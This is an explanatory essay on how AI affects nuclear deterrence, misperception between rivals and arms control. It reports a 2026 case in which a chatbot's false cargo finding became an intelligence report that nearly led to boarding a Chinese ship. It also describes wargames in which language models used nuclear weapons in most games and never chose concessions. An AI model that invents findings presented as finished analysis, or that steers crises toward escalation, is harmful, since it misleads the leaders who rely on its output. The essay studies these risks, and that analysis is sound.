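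Kill Chain calls for an attack when South Korea believes a North Korean launch is imminent. North Korean law allows a nuclear strike when the North believes such an attack is imminent. If the North moved its launchers out of their tunnels to protect them, software designed to detect launch preparations might flag the movement. South Korean leaders would then have minutes to decide whether the North was hiding its missiles or about to fire them. Even if they wanted to destroy only nuclear weapons, they would have to hit hundreds of military targets, and Bowers and Hiim doubt the South could convince the North that the attack would stop there.

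## How does AI change what leaders believe about a rival's power and intentions?

In a fast-moving crisis, a South Korean president would rely heavily on existing beliefs about the North. Governments have always misjudged one another, and AI adds two new sources of error. A rival's software is harder to assess than its missiles, and governments are starting to use AI to work out what their rivals are doing.

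### Why is software harder to judge than missiles?

A silo field takes years to build, and anyone with good satellite pictures can count the silos. But software that finds mobile launchers runs in ordinary data centres, and its owner can test it secretly on old images and improve it overnight. Even a spy who stole a copy wouldn't know how well it worked with the owner's best sensors on a cloudy night.

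This makes it less reassuring to search and find nothing. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is building a new silo field, and a 20 percent chance that it has software able to find most of the planner's launchers. Satellites would reveal 95 percent of real silo fields, but spies would uncover only 20 percent of real software projects. If neither finds anything, and neither ever raises a false alarm, then

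chance of a silo field = (0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1%

chance of the software = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 17%

The planner can almost stop worrying about the silos, but has nearly as much reason as before to fear the software.

Leaders can learn little about a rival's AI capabilities from its own statements. Geist and Lohn (2018) point out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that a state may win concessions from an opponent that merely fears being disarmed, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. A state with a working system also has a reason to keep it secret, because an opponent that understood the software could design decoys to fool it.

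Experts have also been poor judges of how fast AI would improve. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers thought, on average, that AI was about 45 years from doing mathematical research. Their answers ranged from about 15 years to almost 85. AI systems were proving new theorems within a decade of the survey.

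Finding a launcher is useless without a weapon that can reach it in time, and such weapons are easier to observe than the AI that finds the targets. According to RAND estimates that Geist and Lohn describe, an attacker using submarine missiles with a ten-minute flight would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five of 100 kilotons, to be confident of destroying one launcher. Destroying 100 launchers would take 300 of the larger warheads, and a worried government could watch for a force of that size. But an attacker firing accurate nuclear cruise missiles from close by would need only one or two warheads per launcher, so a state that saw such missiles arriving near its borders would have good reason for alarm.

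### Does the threat have to be real?

Geist and Lohn's paper draws on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 15 to 19 people at each. At one, two groups discussed whether AI could track a state's retaliatory weapons well enough to attack them. The group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that it could, but the group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed because most software that learns from data is easy to fool. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that people who advise governments on nuclear weapons may sometimes fear AI more than people who build it do.

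Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising even if it doesn't work, because leaders who think it could disarm them come under pressure to enlarge their arsenal or strike first. They add that a nearly effective system might be even more dangerous than one that works, because it adds to uncertainty. This is plausible for the state that fears being disarmed, which would still have weapons to fire, but less convincing for the attacker. A president whose software found 95 percent of a rival's launchers would have more reason to hold back than one whose software found them all.

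There are four possible cases, depending on whether the capability is real and whether the threatened state believes in it:

| | The threatened state believes in it | The threatened state does not believe in it |
|---|---|---|
| **The capability is real** | The state hides its weapons, builds more or prepares to fire sooner, with good reason. An arms race or a hurried decision may follow. | The state does nothing and peacetime is calm, but it is open to a surprise attack, and may panic if it learns the truth in a crisis. |
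| **The capability is not real** | The state takes the same steps and runs the same risks for nothing. | Nothing changes, unless the owner wrongly trusts its own system and attacks. |

A state that believes a rival's AI threatens its arsenal cannot easily check whether it is right. The Chinese military researchers who worry that American AI could find China's missiles may be right or wrong, but China would have much the same reasons to disperse its launchers either way.

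A government might also overrate its own software for finding a rival's launchers, attack, and then discover that dozens had survived. Geist and Lohn describe a similar mistake about a rival's software. A state might think it had found a pattern of missile launches that the rival's warning system would classify as harmless, and attack expecting no retaliation.

Horowitz expects such errors to change as a technology matures. Early on, in what he calls the automation bias period, users expect too much of it. Later, often after accidents, they expect too little even though the technology keeps improving. He calls this a trust gap and gives the example of leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. With more experience, users' expectations eventually match what the technology can do, which he calls calibration.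 He thinks the early period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because militaries may trust immature warning software or take chances in a crisis because they overestimate how much AI has improved their surveillance.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* is about people's trust in the systems they use themselves. A rival's beliefs about those systems might also swing from exaggerated fear to complacency, but are much less likely to become accurate. American analysts who used a search program every day would learn where it fails, while Chinese planners would see only budgets, speeches and an occasional leak. If American officers distrusted a program that Chinese officers thought almost infallible, both could be wrong in opposite directions.

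Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as vulnerable states that might be tempted to turn to automation. Fear of a rival's AI could therefore push a government to depend on its own AI before the technology is ready.

### How can AI mislead leaders about intentions?

Even a perfect count of a rival's weapons would not show whether the rival meant to use them, so intelligence services also look for signs of intent, such as troop movements, intercepted orders and unusual cargoes. AI can help them find these signs, but it can also corrupt the evidence.

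Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, sometimes invent facts, a fault known as hallucination. An invented fact can seem better supported as more reports repeat it. Suppose leaders think there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is preparing to attack, and that a report of preparations is four times as likely if the rival is preparing as if it is not. One report raises the chance to about 31 percent, and three independent reports raise it to about 88 percent. But if all three repeat the same chatbot's answer, they count as only one report, and the chance is still about 31 percent. If the chatbot made the answer up, the chance stays at 10 percent.

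People may accept an AI system's answer even when they have better evidence. Horowitz describes research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely accurate indicators. Horowitz's work with Lauren Kahn suggests that people who know little about AI are especially likely to trust it too much.

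Geist and Lohn warn that a rival might also deliberately set misleading precedents for an AI system to learn from. For instance, it could send its launchers out on harmless exercises every month until the system treated the movement as normal, and then send them out to fire.

Forgery can make a peaceful state look aggressive. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons. He was responding to an Israeli threat that a hoax website had made up. That hoax was only text, and a convincing fake video of a general ordering an attack might be harder to dismiss, particularly if real missiles were already flying. Intelligence agencies would probably expose the fake, but perhaps only after the public had begun to demand retaliation.

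These errors do more harm when nobody has time to find them. Horowitz argues that people rely more on intuition when they have to decide quickly, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between intuitive and deliberate thought. If AI makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They would then have more reason to adopt launch on warning or to let commanders fire without further orders.

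### The report about the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays what CNN's sources said.

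An analyst at US Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications from classified databases, and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or developed for the government.

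The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military decision-makers, who are used to trusting documents in that format, began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

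The military called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which refers to a "potential AI-hallucination". The letter relies on press reports, so it does not independently confirm what CNN's anonymous sources said.

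The source's remark about a war may be an exaggeration. China might only have protested a boarding, and nobody was preparing to use nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies made such mistakes long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none. In 2026 AI made it easy to produce a wrong answer and present it as finished work.

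The officials caught the error partly because they could still stop the operation. A cargo ship moves slowly enough to leave time to check where a report came from, but a president facing a missile warning would have only minutes.

People also made every decision in this case, so a promise to keep humans in control would not have prevented the mistake. The Arms Control Association warns that, even with such a promise, AI could create "false confidence" in the information leaders rely on. It wants governments to examine conventional sensors and other supporting systems as well as nuclear command. The report about the ship came from this sort of routine intelligence work.

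### What happens when language models play nuclear crises?

A government might also ask an AI system to predict what a rival will do next. To see how language models reason about such questions, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary rival nuclear powers. One state had better technology but weaker conventional forces than the other, whose leader was willing to take risks. All three companies have since released more capable models.

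Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a fear of a first strike. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced a planned action and privately chose its actual one, which could differ, and both sides moved at the same time.

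The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew this had happened.

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones are meant for striking an enemy's homeland.

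| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice. Payne attributes both cases to simulated accidents that escalated its already extreme choices. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so by the fourth turn of the scenario about fear of a first strike. Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

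GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

The models often forecast their opponents fairly well, but some of their worst errors came from relying on past behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. Gemini noted this pattern on the last turn and so predicted a conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. In another game, Claude concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it had not carried out a nuclear threat. Shortly afterwards, GPT-5.2 escalated and won.

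Payne summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

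Payne's games cannot show how real leaders would behave. No people played, so the 86 percent cannot be compared with a human result. The models were trying to win a game, had no cities at risk, and had no ministers or allies to talk them out of a decision. Payne also acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of the scenario's other features.

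The games are better evidence about what a language model might advise. The lack of concessions is the most worrying result, because a leader who wants a way out of a crisis needs an adviser who will suggest one. But a model asked for ways to end a crisis might answer very differently from one asked to play a leader and win.

### Could better analysis calm fears instead?

AI can also correct a false belief. The KGB officer in London who reported an appeal for blood donors had no quick way to show Moscow how common such appeals were. Software that could search years of local newspapers might have done it in seconds.

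Horowitz gives several reasons to think the nuclear dangers of AI may be exaggerated. Militaries want their weapons to work, so they test them thoroughly, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes that software might prevent. If AI could recognise a missile launch sooner, leaders would have more time to think. He adds that a little distrust of a good warning system may be useful, because it encourages people to keep checking.

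Geist and Lohn describe how better intelligence could reduce fear more widely. If states could reliably detect preparations for an attack, allies who shared this information would feel safer with fewer American weapons protecting them, and a smaller American arsenal would in turn reassure rivals. But both sides would need equally good intelligence, peaceful intentions and good reason to trust their analysis. Russia's weak AI industry makes it hard to imagine Russia and the United States having equally good intelligence. An aggressor might also take more risks if better forecasts made him feel sure how his rival would respond.

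The workshop participants agreed that the most dangerous time would be just after AI made something new possible, before people understood its limits. They expected the risk to fall as the technology improved and its users gained experience. This expectation assumes the technology changes slowly enough for people to learn from experience. At the pace of AI development in 2026, a military might replace a model before its officers had discovered where it failed.

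The case that AI will help leaders judge a rival more accurately is strongest for facts that someone can check, such as whether a missile has taken off or what a ship is carrying. It is weaker for intentions, because a rival's leaders may not have decided what to do, and no amount of data can reveal a decision they haven't made.

### How might fear lead to nuclear use?

A mistaken belief would not start a nuclear war by itself. Several things would have to follow from it, and the evidence becomes thinner with each step:

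| Step | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|
| Leaders come to believe that a rival could destroy their weapons | Good: Soviet leaders feared this in the 1980s, and military writers in Russia and China worry about it now |
| They disperse their weapons or prepare to fire them sooner | Good: Soviet submarines cut their launch time from four hours to 20 minutes |
| The rival mistakes these precautions for preparations to attack | Mixed: governments have misread each other's forces, but seldom in a way that clearly brought war closer |
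| The rival raises its own alert, which seems to confirm the original fear | Weak: in 1983 an American officer saw the Soviet alert and chose not to recommend one in reply |
| One side fires | None from real crises: only theory and simulations |

So far, AI's influence is clearest in the first step. Geist and Lohn describe a heated debate in Russia's military press about how vulnerable the country's forces are, in which writers tended to assume the worst about present and future American technology. Around 2000, Russia planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones, but it later began developing a new large silo-based missile, the Sarmat. Geist and Lohn attribute this change to fears that the United States could find the mobile launchers. A Sarmat would be unlikely to survive an attack on its silo without special defences, so Russia would have a strong reason to launch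 it on warning. Geist and Lohn infer their explanation from Russian writings and purchases, but it fits the pattern of a state that loses confidence in its ability to hide its missiles and prepares to launch sooner.

States can misread the purpose of a rival's weapons. For example, Geist and Lohn think Russia probably meant its nuclear-powered torpedo as a last resort for retaliation, but Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon. That misunderstanding arose in peacetime and led to no alert. A similar mistake could be much more dangerous in a crisis, when leaders are more likely to believe a false alarm.

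Geist and Lohn suggest that a state in a crisis might fire its nuclear weapons because it feared losing them, because a disarming strike against it had failed, or by accident, and not only as a deliberate first strike.

A rough calculation shows how small distortions could compound. Suppose each of the last four steps has a 30 percent chance of following from the one before. A frightened government would then end up in a nuclear war about 0.8 percent of the time. If AI raised each chance to 45 percent, war would follow about 4 percent of the time, five times as often, even though each step would still be more likely to fail than to happen. These percentages are invented, and real ones would vary from crisis to crisis. But because the chances multiply, a measure that halved the chance of any one step would also halve the chance of war.

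## What could make both sides feel safer?

States don't need an agreement to harden command posts, keep more submarines at sea or dig extra exits from their tunnels, and none of these steps makes a rival's weapons easier to destroy. They could also follow Schelling's suggestion and help a rival see that no attack is coming. Over the New Year of 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the date, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado and watched the same missile-warning data. The two governments also planned a permanent centre in Moscow, but never opened it.

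No matter how well a state hides its launchers, it still has to worry that its rival's next sensor or computer program will find them. Only the rival can remove that worry, by accepting limits that the first state can check.

### Gottemoeller's plan for a world without hiding places

In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, considered what such limits might be. She expected networks of sensors and AI analysis to expose the mobile missiles and submarines of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France within 20 or 25 years. She thought all five would lose the ability to hide these weapons at about the same time, because they would all keep competing technologically. She called this condition "transparency parity".

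Gottemoeller suggests that equal vulnerability might be stabilising, since a rival could find any extra missile a state built. Jervis's reasoning suggests the opposite, because when two states both rely on vulnerable missiles, they have the most to gain from firing first. Gottemoeller acknowledges that every force would have to stay on high alert. States with few submarines or weak AI would probably become vulnerable well before the others.

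She wants governments to use the time before then to negotiate. They could declare one another's retaliatory forces off limits as targets. They could exchange information about these forces, discuss how to protect them and set up secure lines between leaders. They could restrict particular weapons or technologies, though she concedes that past attempts to control technology are "not encouraging".

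A promise not to target certain weapons would be worth little by itself, but Gottemoeller sees it as a foundation for limits that a rival could verify.

### Which limits could a rival check?

| Proposal | How a rival could check it | Who would probably object | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep submarine hunters and underwater drones out of agreed waters | By listening in its own waters | The United States, which hunts submarines best | Tracking by satellite or in the open ocean |
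| Limit the search for mobile launchers | By counting satellites and drones, but not by inspecting software | Every state that needs the same sensors for conventional war | Better software for the sensors that remain |
| Ban attacks on nuclear command systems | By watching for satellites that come too close; malicious code is much harder to find | States that want to disrupt an enemy's conventional forces | Networks that carry both nuclear and conventional orders |
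| Limit missile defence | By counting interceptors and large radars | The United States, which is building Golden Dome | Short-range defences |
| Give notice of missile tests | By comparing each launch with the notice | Hardly anyone | A deliberate attack |

The limits on physical objects look the most promising because violations are easier to detect. A navy that finds a foreign drone waiting outside its submarine base knows without an inspector that someone has broken the rule, whereas breaking a limit on search software would leave no such evidence.

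Limiting one part of a disarming strike can make up for failing to limit another. Suppose new software finds 95 of a state's 100 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, and the attacker destroys all 95. A defence that can stop ten missiles would stop the remaining five. If a treaty limited the defence to stopping two, three would get through, even with the same search software.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as amended in 1974, allowed each side 100 interceptors at one site, and each could check the other's compliance by satellite because the radars were enormous. The United States left in 2002 because it wanted protection from smaller states, and its desire for that protection is still the main obstacle to a new limit.

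Attacks on command systems are harder to define. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals published in September 2026 by two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a red line against AI attacking those systems autonomously.

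Both proposals would reduce the chance that a faulty program starts a war. They would still leave a president free to order the same attack, and a state that fears a disarming strike worries most about a deliberate one. A ban on all such attacks would address that fear directly. But it would be hard to enforce, because spies and saboteurs break into networks in much the same way, and a state that finds an intruder often can't tell which kind it has found.

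A narrower ban might work better. States could agree to keep their satellites a set distance from one another's early-warning satellites, and each side could monitor compliance from the ground. New START barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to verify the treaty, but that rule lapsed with the treaty.

### Counting missiles without revealing where they are

A state that reveals how many weapons it has can calm a rival that fears a secret build-up, but it can also help the rival target them. If China wanted to prove that only 100 of its 320 desert silos held missiles, it could open every lid for satellites to photograph. An attacker planning to fire two warheads at each silo would then know which 220 to skip, and would need 200 warheads instead of 640.

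American planners faced this problem with the MX. The missile shelters were to have removable ports in their roofs so that the Soviets could count the missiles by satellite. The Americans could then close the ports and shuffle the missiles and decoys again. China could do something similar by moving missiles and decoys between its silos in closed trucks, though this would be slow and expensive.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached a practical compromise on mobile launchers in START, the treaty they signed in 1991. The compromise mattered mostly for Soviet missiles, because the United States had no mobile launchers in service. In peacetime, START confined launchers to home areas of up to five square kilometres, with no more than ten in each. When the Americans asked, crews had 12 hours to open the garage roofs and put the launchers where satellites could see them. Outside these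 areas, the launchers of one base could spread across as much as 125,000 square kilometres. In a crisis, the Soviet Union could send them all out and suspend inspections.

Li estimates that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy launchers across about 26 square kilometres. One warhead could therefore destroy all ten launchers in a home area, but covering the whole deployment area would take at least 4,700 warheads, more than the United States has in its stockpile today. START thus made launchers easy to count at home while leaving them free to hide when they were most likely to need to.

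This worked because a day-old count of launchers is still useful, whereas a moving launcher's position may be useless after half an hour. AI threatens that difference if it lets satellites track launchers continuously from the moment they leave their bases. Launchers counted in the morning could then be targeted that afternoon. To escape tracking, crews would need tunnels with several exits or some other cover.

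New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, also allowed some concealment. It banned concealment that would obstruct verification but exempted normal cover at missile bases. Each missile had its own identification number, so an inspector who found an unlisted number would have evidence of cheating. If a state declared 100 launchers, hid 20 more among them, and let inspectors check ten of the 120 at random, the inspectors would have about an 85 percent chance of finding at least one undeclared launcher. A state that cheated carefully would keep the extra launchers somewhere else, so inspectors would also need satellite images and the right to visit suspicious sites.

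Encryption could also help a rival count a state's launchers without learning where to target them. The state could record where every launcher was at noon on a given day, encrypt each entry separately and give its rival the encrypted list. Weeks later, the rival would choose a few entries for the state to unlock and compare them with its satellite pictures from that day. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues proposed sealed declarations of this kind for nuclear warheads. The launchers would have moved before their positions were unlocked, but software might use many old positions to work out where crews like to hide.

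Gottemoeller points out that the sensors and software that make forces vulnerable could also improve verification. Commercial satellite images have already let private researchers find China's silo fields without China's cooperation. The images are much less useful for counting the warheads inside missiles, which still requires on-site inspections.

### Life after New START

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. The treaty had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead. By the time it expired, it already provided much less reassurance than it once had. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

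President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026). The Americans wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the newspaper Kommersant (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended, a source told Kommersant there was no dialogue. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

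Putin's offer did not include inspections, so neither side could have counted the other's warheads with much confidence. It would still have discouraged both sides from loading stored warheads onto missiles. Russia's ambassador in Geneva said in July that the Americans had confirmed they were ready to load theirs quickly and to convert some aircraft back to nuclear roles. Russian officials blame Washington for the treaty's end, but Perry World House also cites Russia's war in Ukraine.

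A treaty among the United States, Russia and China would be harder still. The United States wants a force large enough to deter Russia and China together, but either country could see a force that size as large enough to disarm it. China has little reason to accept a limit that would freeze its arsenal at a fraction of the size of the other two. It would also have to let foreigners count its weapons, which it has always protected partly by keeping rivals unsure how many it has.

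### Human control and fail-safe reviews

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle does not limit software that might find a rival's missiles. Lora Saalman of SIPRI has noted that both countries show signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne.

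Jiang wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they don't use the phrase for different practices. One military might mean that an officer has to approve every step, while another might mean that an officer has 30 seconds to stop a plan the computer has already chosen. Even with a good definition, compliance would be hard to verify, since neither side will let the other watch its command centre at work.

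Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wants a formal commitment, ideally a binding one. He also proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. And he wants states to stop planning for prompt retaliation. Ending launch on warning would lower the risk of a mistaken war more than any statement about human control. But a state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack is unlikely to give up launch on warning, so protecting the missiles has to come first.

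Fail-safe reviews don't require rival states to trust each other. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams describes them as regular, independent examinations of how a country's nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by misjudgement or without permission. She argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems mostly behave as designed and can be tested adequately. She adds that AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI.

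A useful review would therefore cover more than the launch order. Reviewers could check whether a single program processes data from every warning sensor, or whether a chatbot wrote part of an intelligence briefing. Fixing such faults makes both a state and its rival safer, even if the rival doesn't do the same. Governments could share their review methods without revealing what they had found. The reviews would reduce the danger of a false alarm, but they wouldn't make missiles harder to destroy. Leaders would still fear a disarming strike, and that fear makes them more likely to believe a false alarm.

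### Crisis lines and notice of tests

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a wider dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed. Their governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and would cover how to test advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his speech and adds that Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

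Jiang had proposed a military hotline for similar reasons. If one country's defensive software responded to suspicious activity and the other took the response for an attack, an official could call to say that the action was accidental or still under investigation.

A hotline helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States, Chinese officials refused to take American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days, far too long for a missile warning. A caller can also lie, so a hotline works best when the other side can check what the caller says.

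Advance notice of missile tests helps countries distinguish a test from an attack. A 1988 agreement commits Washington and Moscow to announce long-range missile launches at least 24 hours ahead, and China has a similar agreement with Russia. The notice also has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the radar crew had not heard about it.

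Perry World House thinks concern about AI could make possible agreements that traditional arms control cannot reach. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date as fast as AI models do. It also notes that civilian testing standards are partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. The argument about slow adoption fits nuclear command systems better than intelligence work, because an analyst can start using a chatbot in an afternoon.

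### What did Trump, Xi and Putin agree in Shenzhen?

On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in China and promised a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The nuclear passage, the last of four points, contains no dates, limits or inspections and does not mention AI.

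The United States, China and Russia are at least starting to talk. The United States and China had not met to discuss nuclear arms control since November 2023, because China stopped the talks over American arms for Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement before the summit left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission might reflect a real change in China's position, or Xi might only have been polite as the host.

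That morning, Trump described a possible bargain in which China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do. If those came from the military stockpile, the United States would still have about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China. It could protect its force by taking many of the 2,000 from submarine missiles while keeping every submarine and silo.

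Kimball told the Associated Press, in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), that the meeting could at best start a process that leads to sustained negotiations. The sentence about nuclear war guarantees little by itself, since all five recognised nuclear powers endorsed it in January 2022 and Russia invaded Ukraine weeks later.

### Would restraint give away an American advantage?

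The United States probably leads the world in hunting submarines and finding mobile missiles. Supporters of counterforce argue that these skills could save American cities if deterrence failed, and that limits on them would bind an open country more tightly than a secretive one. They could also argue that China might take more risks over Taiwan if it did not fear for its arsenal.

Whether the advantage is worth keeping depends on how much harm it would prevent and how much more likely it makes war. If it would reduce the harm from a nuclear war by a fraction *f*, it lowers the expected harm only if

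chance of war with the advantage ÷ chance of war without it < 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

If a disarming strike would prevent a quarter of the harm from a war, the ability to launch one does more harm than good once it makes war more than a third more likely. If the strike would prevent nine-tenths of the harm, war could become almost ten times as likely before the ability did more harm than good. A successful strike on North Korea might prevent that much. A strike on China would probably prevent much less, because more missiles would survive or launch before the strike landed.

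This calculation leaves out the leverage the advantage might give in a crisis short of war. It also assumes that the United States could keep its lead. Gottemoeller expects the American lead in sensing to be short-lived, which is a reason to trade part of it while a rival would still offer something in return. But some of it is hard to trade, because a navy that offered to stop following particular submarines would be admitting that it can follow them.

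Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would be easier to bargain over, because rivals could count them and the United States has not yet bought a full system. The United States could offer to limit them if China left some of its new silos empty and accepted occasional checks. Such a deal would not limit American search software, so China would still want to keep its tunnels and decoys.
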